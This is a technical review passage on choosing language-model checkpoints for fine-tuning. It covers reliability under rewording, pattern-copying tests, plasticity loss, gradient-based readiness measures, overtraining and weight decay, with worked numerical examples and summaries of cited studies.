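Qwen3-8B became less dependable even though its accuracy improved about as much as the others' did, so a developer who saw only the accuracy would miss the decline.

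Some of the measured change in question accessibility is noise. In the 19 changes where accuracy moved by one point or less, a median of 18% of the questions still changed in accessibility. But 5.5% to 11.6% of GSM8K questions also changed when four unchanged models were tested twice. Rewording a question changes answers more than repeating it does. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two attempts by Qwen3-8B at the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for attempts at different wordings.

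The 119 changes show that reliability can change in ways accuracy doesn't reveal. None of them involved training a checkpoint further, so they don't show how often fine-tuning or RL causes such a change.

A developer can build an accessibility profile with no more prompts than an ordinary test by using two wordings for half of the questions instead of one wording for all of them. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the share answered correctly on both wordings was then usually within 5 points of its value in the full data. That is accurate enough to detect a large fall, such as the 23.2 points of reliable share that Qwen3-32B lost on MMLU in its reasoning mode, but not to separate two checkpoints that differ by 2 or 3 points.

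### Tests that separate copying from solving

A model can get the right answer by a method that will fail elsewhere. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes tests in which a shortcut and a proper solution lead to different answers. In one, the prompt contains three worked addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3. The model then has to calculate 68 − 60. It will answer 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

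Other tests use the same idea. Some label positive film reviews "negative" in the examples, to see whether the model follows the examples or falls back on what the words normally mean. Others ask questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. In most of the tests, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, so a base model doesn't lose marks for bad formatting.

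They ran these tests on many pretraining checkpoints of four open models. On the arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They call these sudden switches mode-hopping. On ten ordinary datasets, covering tasks such as topic classification and mathematics problems, accuracy changed smoothly during pretraining. A developer watching only the ordinary tests would have had no reason to treat the checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens differently from its neighbours.

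The switches also appear in the probabilities, so they aren't caused by marking each answer as right or wrong. Training a checkpoint for one more step, even with a large learning rate, hardly changed the results, so the switches don't come from the small changes made by individual updates. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them.

Still, a small shift in the balance between copying and solving could cause the fall from 81% to 0%, because every question in the arithmetic test gives the model the same opportunity to copy. Since the questions are not independent, the variance formula above would greatly underestimate the uncertainty, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help much. The developer needs several different tests, and should run them on neighbouring checkpoints as well.

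A checkpoint's result on one test is often a poor guide to its result on another. On the reviews with reversed labels, the correlation between results on two film-review datasets, SST2 and IMDB, was only 0.43 across checkpoints. Between sentiment and topic datasets it was below 0.1, but results on reworded versions of the same dataset were strongly correlated. This suggests that a single score can't capture how far a checkpoint solves rather than copies, although the correlations were higher in larger models. The researchers still found checkpoints that did consistently well or badly across the tests, and from these they chose the pair at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens for their post-training experiment.

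### Whether a profile survives a change of test conditions

Small changes in how a test is run can also have large effects. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that operate a computer by writing commands in the Bash language. When a command goes to a remote machine, an extra layer of software may interpret its quotation marks and other special characters a second time, which can change what the command does.

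OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94.6% of 56 tasks when its commands ran directly. The same commands completed only 30.4% when sent through an extra layer. When the model was told about the layer and allowed to write new commands, it completed 91.1%. The layer did a lot of damage, and the model made up for nearly all of it by changing its commands. Comparing only the first and last results would miss this, because they differ by just two tasks.

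Six of the eight model configurations recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points when told about the layer, while the other two recovered nothing. The strongest models scored similarly when their commands ran directly, so their ability to adapt separated them better. But the models' ranking was fairly stable. Only one of 26 comparable pairs clearly changed places, and four more did so by a single task.

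Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes a way to measure the stability of a whole profile. The tester changes the conditions, for example by adding a delay or removing a tool, and repeats all the tests. The correlation between the old and new profiles shows whether the model has kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses. If r̄ is the average correlation over several changes of conditions (calculated on a scale that makes correlations suitable for averaging), the index is

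stability = (1 + r̄) / 2

This is a proposal, and Reynolds reports no experiment with it. An index of 0.5 is a very poor result, because it means the old and new profiles are uncorrelated. A nearly flat profile can also get a very low index from small changes in scores. If a model scores 61, 60 and 59 in the original test and 59, 60 and 61 in the retest, the correlation is −1 and the index is 0, although no score has moved by more than two points.

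The level-and-shape split handles this case better. The shape term between the two tests is only 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, far below what chance would produce with 100 independent questions per skill. A developer can use the same calculation to decide whether to act on a difference between two checkpoints. They test each checkpoint twice under slightly different conditions, such as with reworded questions, and calculate the shape term between its two profiles. If the shape term between the checkpoints is no larger than the terms between repeat tests of each one, the developer has no good reason to choose between the checkpoints based on profile shape. If it is much larger, the difference is probably real, though it may not help forecast how much each checkpoint will gain from training.

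## Why models that behave identically can learn differently

Two checkpoints can have the same behavioural profile and still learn at different speeds. More tests won't always reveal the difference, because further training changes a model's weights, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. This can happen even in a network with only two weights.

### Two networks with the same outputs

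Take a network that receives a number x and outputs

f(x) = a · relu(w · x)

where w is the input weight, a is the output weight, and relu is a function that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has w = 1 and a = 1. Network B has w = 2 and a = 0.5. For a positive x, A outputs x and B outputs 0.5 · 2x, which is also x. For a negative x, both output 0. No test of their outputs can tell them apart.

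We now train both networks on one example, x = 1 with a target of 2, using the loss L = ½(f − 2)². Both output 1, so the error e = f − 2 is −1 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, is e · a for w and e · w for a. One step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weights.

| | Network A | Network B |
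|---|---|---|
| Weights (w, a) before the step | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Gradient for (w, a) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Weights (w, a) after the step | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.05, 0.7) |
| Output after the step | 1.21 | 1.435 |
| Loss after the step | 0.312 | 0.160 |

For any learning rate η, multiplying out the new weights gives

new output = 1 + η · (w² + a²) + η²

The networks' behaviour determines the product w · a, but the size of the change depends on w² + a², which is 2 for A and 4.25 for B. When the product is 1, this sum is at least 2 and has no upper limit.

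B's advantage also depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, A's output moves to 2.25 and its loss falls to 0.031. B's output overshoots to 3.375 and its loss rises to 0.945.

A forecast based on behaviour alone must be the same for both networks. If A and B are equally common, the best forecast of the output after one step at the lower rate is 1.3225, which is wrong by 0.1125 for either network. Even a profile containing the answer to every possible question is therefore not enough to predict the output after that step exactly.

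### What the example proves

*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) explains that the same rescaling works for any neuron in a larger relu network. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes how the network trains but not its outputs. Most language models use smoother functions than relu, such as GELU, for which rescaling preserves the outputs only approximately, but they have exact symmetries elsewhere. A standard attention layer, which controls how a model combines information from different tokens, multiplies "queries" by "keys", so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights doesn't change the output.

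Two networks can even behave identically before and after training while differing internally. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) studied a network of eight identical neurons learning a target that one neuron could compute. When all eight had the same balance between input and output weights, they shared the task equally. When one had relatively large output weights and the other seven had relatively large input weights, that one neuron learned the whole task and the others' contributions shrank to nothing. Both networks made the same predictions at the start and converged on the same predictions by the end.

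These results show that no behavioural profile can be sufficient for every possible collection of models, but behaviour may still be a good predictor among models that developers actually train. If a training method always produced networks with w = a, the output would reveal both weights, and behaviour would be sufficient. Checkpoints from one run share an initialisation and an optimiser, so their internal balance may vary little. Wang also shows that gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference a² − w² constant for each neuron, unless weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) gradually removes it.

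The gap between A and B also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which is common in language-model training, adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. Its first update would increase every weight in A and B by about 0.1, whatever the size of its gradient. A would then output 1.21 and B would output 1.26, so the gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.225.

There is some evidence that rescaling affects how ordinary networks learn. Lebeurrier and colleagues rescaled newly initialised image classifiers to make training more efficient, without changing their outputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rescaled networks needed up to 1.5 times fewer epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the training images. Another type of network reached a best accuracy of 80% on new images, compared with 77% without rescaling. The benefit shrank at higher learning rates. Because the researchers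 chose these scales deliberately, the results don't show how much the checkpoints of a normal run differ in this way. Rescaled copies are still convenient for checking a training probe, since any difference in their response must come from inside the network.

### What changes inside a network that loses plasticity

Most studies of lost plasticity involve training networks on long sequences of tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe loss of plasticity in image classifiers over thousands of tasks. Researchers have proposed four main internal causes, several of which can leave a model's present behaviour unchanged.

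Inactive units are the simplest cause. Suppose network C has w = −1 and a = 1, and network D has w = 1 and a = 0. Both output 0 for every positive x. On the training example above, D's output weight and output both rise to 0.2. C's gradient is zero for both weights, so training on positive inputs will never change it. A test with only positive inputs can't detect this difference in readiness to learn.

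Units can become inactive when the training task suddenly changes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained a small network with Adam to memorise random labels for images, then replaced the labels. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The first average responds faster to a jump in the gradients, so the steps just after the change were far too large and pushed most of the relu units into the region where they output 0. Different Adam settings prevented this. A unit can also fail if its input is always positive, because relu then returns the input unchanged and the unit no longer helps the network to represent curved relationships.

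Growing weights can also make a network learn more slowly at the same settings without changing its behaviour. Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the effect of the weights' overall size on the output. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Because the step is half as large and the weights are twice as large, plain gradient descent changes their direction only a quarter as much. With Adam, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient, their direction changes about half as much. *SingularClip* (2026) describes this as a decay in the effective learning rate.

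The third proposed cause is a fall in the rank of the network's internal representation. For each input, the last hidden layer produces a list of activations, and the rank is the number of independent directions in which these lists vary. Effective rank also accounts for how evenly the variation is spread. It is 4 when four directions are equally strong, but about 1.2 when one has 97% of the total strength and the others have 1% each. A network with low rank represents many inputs in nearly the same way, which makes it hard to learn different answers for them. Duplicate units can lower the rank, and they persist because units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting selected units during training, raised the rank and restored the ability to learn.

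The fourth is curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots. The greatest curvature at the starting point is 1 for network A and 4 for network B, which is why B failed at the learning rate of 0.5. If a network has sharp curvature in one direction and little in another, a step small enough for the first makes slow progress along the second. Lyle and colleagues found that training sharpened the loss surface more than equally large random changes to the weights did. It also increased interference, in which a step that improves the answer to one input worsens the answer to another. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) emphasises a different problem, the disappearance of directions that have any curvature.

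None of these causes explains every case. In Lyle and colleagues' 2023 experiments, weight size, rank and the number of dead units each failed to track plasticity consistently across tasks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that several mechanisms can operate independently, so fixing one may leave the others in place. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay worked well across the paper's tests. Abrupt changes did more harm than gradual ones. Replacing 1% of an image dataset's labels at a time hardly affected later learning, while replacing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline.

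### Predicting gains from the gradient

A developer could try to avoid the problem with behavioural profiles by measuring the network's internals directly. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested whether such measurements can forecast learning. The outcome they forecast is the k-step gain, the share of the starting loss that k updates remove on average:

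G⁽ᵏ⁾ = (L₀ − E[Lₖ]) / L₀

where L₀ is the loss before training and E[Lₖ] the expected loss after k updates. At the learning rate of 0.1, the one-step gain is 38% for network A and 68% for network B. Dividing by the starting loss allows a fairer comparison with a checkpoint that has little loss left to remove.

A network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn a particular task at all. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs. Each of the first 98 activates its own hidden unit, the last two activate none, and the output weights are all zero. The representation has a rank of 98 out of a possible 100, which looks healthy. Now suppose the task is to output 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and 0 for the rest. The network already gives the right answer for the first 98 inputs, and it has no active unit with which to learn the other two. Its gradient is zero, so training never reduces its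 loss, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. A network with enough randomly weighted hidden units would very probably remove most of the loss in one step.

The rank of the neural tangent kernel fails in the same way. This kernel is a table of how strongly an update on each input would affect the output for every other input. Both ranks describe how many different things a network could learn, but neither accounts for the answers the new task requires. The researchers designed these networks to expose the flaw and don't claim that ordinary training produces them.

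Their alternative, optimization readiness (OR), uses the gradient on the new task. It multiplies the strength of the gradient by its reliability:

OR = S · R, where S = ‖g‖² / L and R = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here g is the average gradient over the whole task, ‖g‖² is the sum of its squared entries, L is the current loss, and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches of examples. R is 1 if every batch gives the same gradient, and it approaches 0 as noise dominates. No behavioural test could tell networks A and B apart, but their OR values differ. Both have only one training example, so R = 1, and OR is 2 / 0.5 = 4 for A and 4.25 / 0.5 = 8.5 for B.

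OR also gives a lower bound on the gain from one step. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance the weights move. The average fall in loss is then at least

η · ‖g‖² − ½ · β · η² · ‖g‖² / R

The first term is the improvement that would occur if the slope stayed constant, and the second is the most that curvature and noise can take away. Dividing by L and setting α = ηβ / R gives a bound proportional to OR. Wang and colleagues state it in a slightly weaker form:

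G⁽¹⁾ ≥ α(1 − α) / β · OR, if 0 < η < R / β

The condition on the learning rate matters because OR doesn't depend on η. At a learning rate of 0.5, OR still ranks B above A, even though A's loss falls by 94% and B's almost doubles. Even when the condition holds, each checkpoint is guaranteed only a minimum gain, so the one with the higher OR may not gain more.

The researchers therefore tested the rankings on two standard problems. One was a regression task whose inputs change slowly, using networks with two hidden layers of 5 units. The other was recognising handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged differently for each task, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. They trained 20 networks through 1,000 regression tasks and another 20 through 800 digit tasks, saving a checkpoint every five tasks. The figures below show how often each measurement correctly ranked a pair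 of checkpoints by their gain on a new task. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measurement | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the curvature matrix | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

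On the digit tasks, networks with more active units usually gained less, the opposite of what the inactive-unit explanation predicts. OR did best throughout, though its lead over effective rank after 100 steps on the digits was only 2.6 percentage points. Its success after one step isn't surprising, because it uses almost the same gradient that the step will follow. The results after 100 steps are more informative, but that is much less training than fine-tuning a language model involves, and the researchers tested no language models.

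OR needs labelled examples from the planned task and access to the weights, but no training. On the regression task, it remained the most accurate measurement when calculated from only 10 examples. On the digits, it became less accurate with fewer examples and was sometimes less accurate than effective rank calculated from the full data.

### Evidence from language models

The main 2026 evidence on plasticity loss in language models comes from one project with two write-ups. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* is a paper by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the company Zyphra, and *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning* is Zyphra's own account. Both describe the same models, languages and fitted equation, so neither independently confirms the other.

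The team trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles of 40 billion tokens, or 1.92 trillion tokens in total. After each cycle, the team trained the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese as a probe and recorded the area under the loss curve. They reset the optimiser before every language, so stale running averages in Adam can't explain the results.

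At first, learning other languages helped with Vietnamese. The area under the loss curve fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. It later began to rise in all eight models. The team took the lowest point of each smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of language tasks before the onset.

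| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Tokens before onset | Onset from the fitted equation (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

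Larger models clearly lasted longer. The team also concludes that increasing model size brings diminishing returns, because the equation implies that doubling the size delays the onset by a factor of only 1.77. This conclusion is less certain, because the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is less than two standard errors from 1, which would mean no diminishing returns. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the equation predicts onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly agrees with earlier work in which models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but the estimate extrapolates to a model three times larger than any in the experiment.

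A model can also pass the onset and still do at least as well as it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after 80 billion tokens, but its result on Vietnamese didn't become worse than after the first cycle until 320 billion. The effects are small enough that the order of the languages matters. In the 5-million-parameter model, the area under the Vietnamese loss curve was 1.6% lower after training on English than after Russian. A larger area could also reflect a worse starting loss rather than slower learning.

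The three smallest models also eventually did worse on Vietnamese when the team trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language are not the only cause. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

No internal measurement explained the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell between cycles 8 and 20 while learning got worse. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose over the first seven cycles while learning improved. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became dormant (their activity was at most 1% of the layer's average). But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after cycle 5 while learning continued to deteriorate. The team also looked for attention heads (the separate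 parts of an attention layer) that spread their attention almost evenly or concentrated it on very few tokens, but these changes didn't consistently match the decline either.

In a separate experiment, *FIRE* (2026) continued pretraining language models from earlier and later checkpoints. The later ones reached a worse loss on the new data, which again suggests that long pretraining reduces plasticity. But resetting all the weights gave even worse results. The 2024 paper by Lyle and colleagues counts a network as having lost plasticity only if it learns less effectively than a randomly initialised one, so these checkpoints would not qualify. A developer would have good reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint, but not to discard the pretrained weights.

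## Choosing a checkpoint for supervised fine-tuning

A developer choosing a base checkpoint for SFT can take the one with the lowest pretraining loss or the highest benchmark average. This is usually the right choice when the candidates' scores are far apart, but when they are close, the checkpoint that scores better before SFT is sometimes worse after it.

### Equal loss and flatness

Liu, Xie, Li and Ma showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that pretraining loss doesn't fully determine how well a language model does on later tasks. Using simplified datasets, they produced models that all had the lowest possible pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks. They did this by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, making the model larger, or changing the training algorithm. Models at flatter minima of the pretraining loss tended to do better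 on the later tasks.

A model is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise its loss. A common measure is the trace of the Hessian, tr(H), which adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. If a model is at a minimum and we add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, its loss rises on average by about

½ · σ² · tr(H)

If pretraining had taught networks A and B from the previous section, which had the same outputs but different weights, to output 1 for an input of 1, both would have a loss of 0. The trace, w² + a², would be 2 for A and 4.25 for B, so noise of 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.010 for A and 0.021 for B. A is the flatter network, yet B learned the new task faster at the lower learning rate. Flatness describes how well a model keeps what it has learned while its weights change, but it is a less reliable guide to how quickly the model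 will learn something else.

The 2022 result was a correlation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* provides stronger evidence, because the researchers changed pretraining to make models flatter. They tried large learning rates, a shorter final period of lowering the learning rate, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, then applies it to the original weights. Models with 20 million to 150 million parameters then did better after post-training on five datasets, with up to 80% less forgetting of what they had learned in pretraining. A short SAM stage applied to an existing checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. This suggests that a developer can still improve a checkpoint after most of its pretraining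 is over.

### The free-energy criterion

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, combine loss and flatness in a single number called the downstream free energy. It measures how much of the region around a checkpoint consists of weights that suit the new task:

free energy = −log ∫ e^(−n · L(w)) · φ(w) dw

Here L(w) is the average loss on the new task with weights w, n is the number of fine-tuning examples, and φ(w) is a function that is largest for weights near the checkpoint. A low free energy means there are many good weights nearby, so the developer should choose the checkpoint with the lowest free energy.

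The formula is easier to understand for a model with only one weight. If the loss rises like a parabola with curvature c around its lowest nearby value ℓ, then

free energy ≈ n · ℓ + ½ · log(n · c) + constant

Suppose checkpoint P can reach a loss 0.01 lower than checkpoint Q on the new task, but its curvature is 100 times as great. With n examples, the lower loss favours P by 0.01n, and the greater curvature favours Q by ½ · log(100), or about 2.3. With 100 examples, P's advantage is only 1, so Q is the better choice under the criterion. With 1,000 examples P is better, and the two are equal at about 230. Flatness therefore matters most when fine-tuning data is scarce. In a model with many weights, the effect of curvature adds up across directions, so flatness can still determine the choice with far more examples.

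A developer usually can't calculate this integral for a large model, and may not have the fine-tuning data yet. Munn and Wei use the free energy on the pretraining data as a stand-in, and report that it correlates with performance after fine-tuning. But because this number is calculated without the new task, it ranks the checkpoints in the same order for every task. A developer couldn't use it to pick one checkpoint for mathematics and another for reasoning that carries over to science, a choice that arose with the checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*.

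### Pretraining for too long

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues report the best-known case of a better base model becoming a worse fine-tuned one. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of three open models (OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B) and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the Anthropic-HH and TULU datasets, or to answer questions about images, using the LLaVA method. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint to get the best result on the fine-tuning task, so the later checkpoints did not suffer from settings that suited only the earlier ones.

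Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on every test as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions, and was back at the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but not on every measure:

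| Fine-tuning of OLMo-1B | Result on the fine-tuning task | Results on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Worse on AlpacaEval | Worse on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA |
| Answering questions about images | No decline | Worse on PIQA, and further below the base model on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande |

The differences are small. Each result is an average over three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but not the variation between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. The downward trend over several checkpoints is therefore better evidence than the difference between any two. The comparison is also confounded because the learning rate falls during pretraining, so the later checkpoints differ in both the amount of data seen and the learning rate.

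To remove this confound, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run, then added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

θ is the list of weights, Σ describes the spread of the weights before training, and γ sets the amount of noise. Springer and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code and question answering produced the same pattern.

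Progressive sensitivity leads to overtraining because the improvement from more pretraining slows down while the damage from changing the weights keeps growing. An invented formula shows how they interact. Let t be the amount of pretraining in trillions of tokens and m the size of the later weight change, and suppose that

loss after the change = 2.5 + 0.3 / t + 0.048 · m² · t

The second term shrinks with more pretraining and the third grows. Their sum is lowest at t = 2.5 / m. With m = 1, pretraining beyond 2.5 trillion tokens makes the final model worse. Doubling m lowers the turning point to 1.25 trillion, and halving it raises the turning point to 5 trillion. The experiments showed an effect in the same direction, with the decline beginning earlier when the noise or learning rate was higher. A developer can delay overtraining by fine-tuning more gently, but a model that changes less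 may also learn less of the new task.

Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens under the same fine-tuning and evaluation. Larger models may avoid it entirely, or they may only reach the turning point later. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model has seen only about 430 per parameter after 3 trillion tokens. If the onset depended on that ratio, the larger model would reach it at 17.5 trillion tokens. If the onset grew with model size as slowly as the onset of plasticity loss did in Zyphra's multilingual models, it would come at about 12.5 trillion. Nobody has shown that either rule applies here, but the question matters in practice because Meta trained the slightly larger Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens.

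Other experiments suggest that whether late checkpoints are worse starting points depends on what a developer measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. With longer pretraining, loss on new examples from the same dataset kept falling, while loss on a different collection of chats stopped improving or got slightly worse. Yet when judges compared the models' answers, models fine-tuned from later checkpoints won nearly half the time against one fine-tuned from the final checkpoint, so the choice among late checkpoints hardly mattered for chat quality. Longer pretraining also made a model's behaviour depend more on the SFT dataset.

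A checkpoint's age may not be the main reason it fine-tunes badly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had done well on tests that distinguish solving from copying, also generalised better after SFT than the last pretraining checkpoint and the one after midtraining. A second experiment used 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples to test whether safety training would affect more than the first few tokens of a response. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint did best there too. Behaviour on the solving and copying tests switches back and forth during pretraining, so a developer who just stopped early could choose a bad checkpoint.

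### Weight decay during pretraining

Han and colleagues held the amount of pretraining constant and varied weight decay. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, the optimiser AdamW makes its usual update and then subtracts γλθ from each weight θ. Many developers use λ = 0.1. The researchers pretrained models from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families on either 20 or 140 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks: six that require step-by-step reasoning, five on language understanding and common sense, and one on safety.

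They compared the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best average result after SFT on the reasoning tasks:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
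| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best after SFT. The OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter are the most relevant to current practice, because developers now train small models for much longer than 20 tokens per parameter. Among these models, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model. But more weight decay doesn't always help. Very large values, such as 10, could badly damage pretraining, and the best value after SFT was lower in the longer runs.

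The two choices agreed only in the 4-billion-parameter group, the largest that the researchers tested. This could be a coincidence, since there was only one group of that size and a small number of settings. It is also unclear whether the two choices would still disagree in models with tens of billions of parameters. The researchers varied the learning rate during pretraining, and the learning rate, weight decay and batch size during SFT, so the disagreement in the smaller models is unlikely to be due to one particular combination of settings.

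Han and colleagues found that higher weight decay changed the models in three ways that could plausibly explain the better results after SFT. It made their internal representations more linearly separable, which means that a flat boundary could divide inputs of different kinds, so SFT may have less to reorganise. It also constrained the attention matrices and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data. All three changes came from the same intervention, so their separate effects on the results are unknown.

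Another possible reason is that weight decay controls how long the model retains the effect of old updates. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so an update fades over roughly 1/(γλ) steps. If the learning rate were a constant 0.0003, this would take about 33,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and 3,300 with 1.0.

A developer who has finished pretraining can't change the weight decay it used, but the result is a reason for caution about base models that other laboratories release. A team that tuned its settings for the lowest loss may have given up some performance after SFT. The same may be true of other pretraining choices. *TailSFT* (2026) cites work by Yano and colleagues in which different pretraining schedules improved SFT results despite weaker scores before SFT. *Front-Loading Reasoning*, by Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues,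 concludes that high-quality pretraining data can have an effect that appears only after SFT.

### Solution density around a checkpoint

Sensitivity to noise puts old abilities at risk, but random changes to the weights can also improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers made 1,000 copies of a model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, and scored the copies on reasoning tasks. Solution density is the share of nearby weight settings that outperform the original on a task. Like free energy, it describes how many good solutions surround a checkpoint, but a developer can estimate it by sampling instead of calculating an integral.

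If the density, the fraction of random copies that are improvements, is p, then N random copies include at least one improvement with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 copies, this is 63% for a density of 1% and about 10% for a density of 0.1%. *Neural Thickets* reports that density rose with model size and was high enough for random guessing to work as post-training. Most of the helpful changes improved some tasks and harmed others. Combining the answers of several good copies improved the results further.

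Neighbourhood density would help a developer choose a checkpoint for SFT only if it predicted differences after SFT between candidates with similar scores. The larger models in this experiment had denser neighbourhoods but were also more capable, so density may have added little to what their scores already showed. Chance can also make a neighbourhood look dense. If the noisy copies were exactly as good as the original, nearly half would still score higher on a finite test, so the developer has to confirm the improvements on new questions.

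*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection to the idea that these copies are already experts. Its experiments left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as changing all the weights, or better. Changing a single block of layers also produced much of the improvement. For small noise ε in the weights, the logits change by approximately J · ε, where J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each weight. Noise in the weights therefore acts largely as noise in the logits, and most of the benefit comes from producing varied answers, then selecting and voting among them.

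If Dufour and colleagues are right, a developer may learn little from solution density that they couldn't learn from repeated sampling. The developer can easily check this by measuring the density with noise in the weights and again with noise in the logits. If both measurements rank the checkpoints in the same order, there is no reason to think that the one that takes more compute provides extra information about SFT.

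### When the better base model stays ahead

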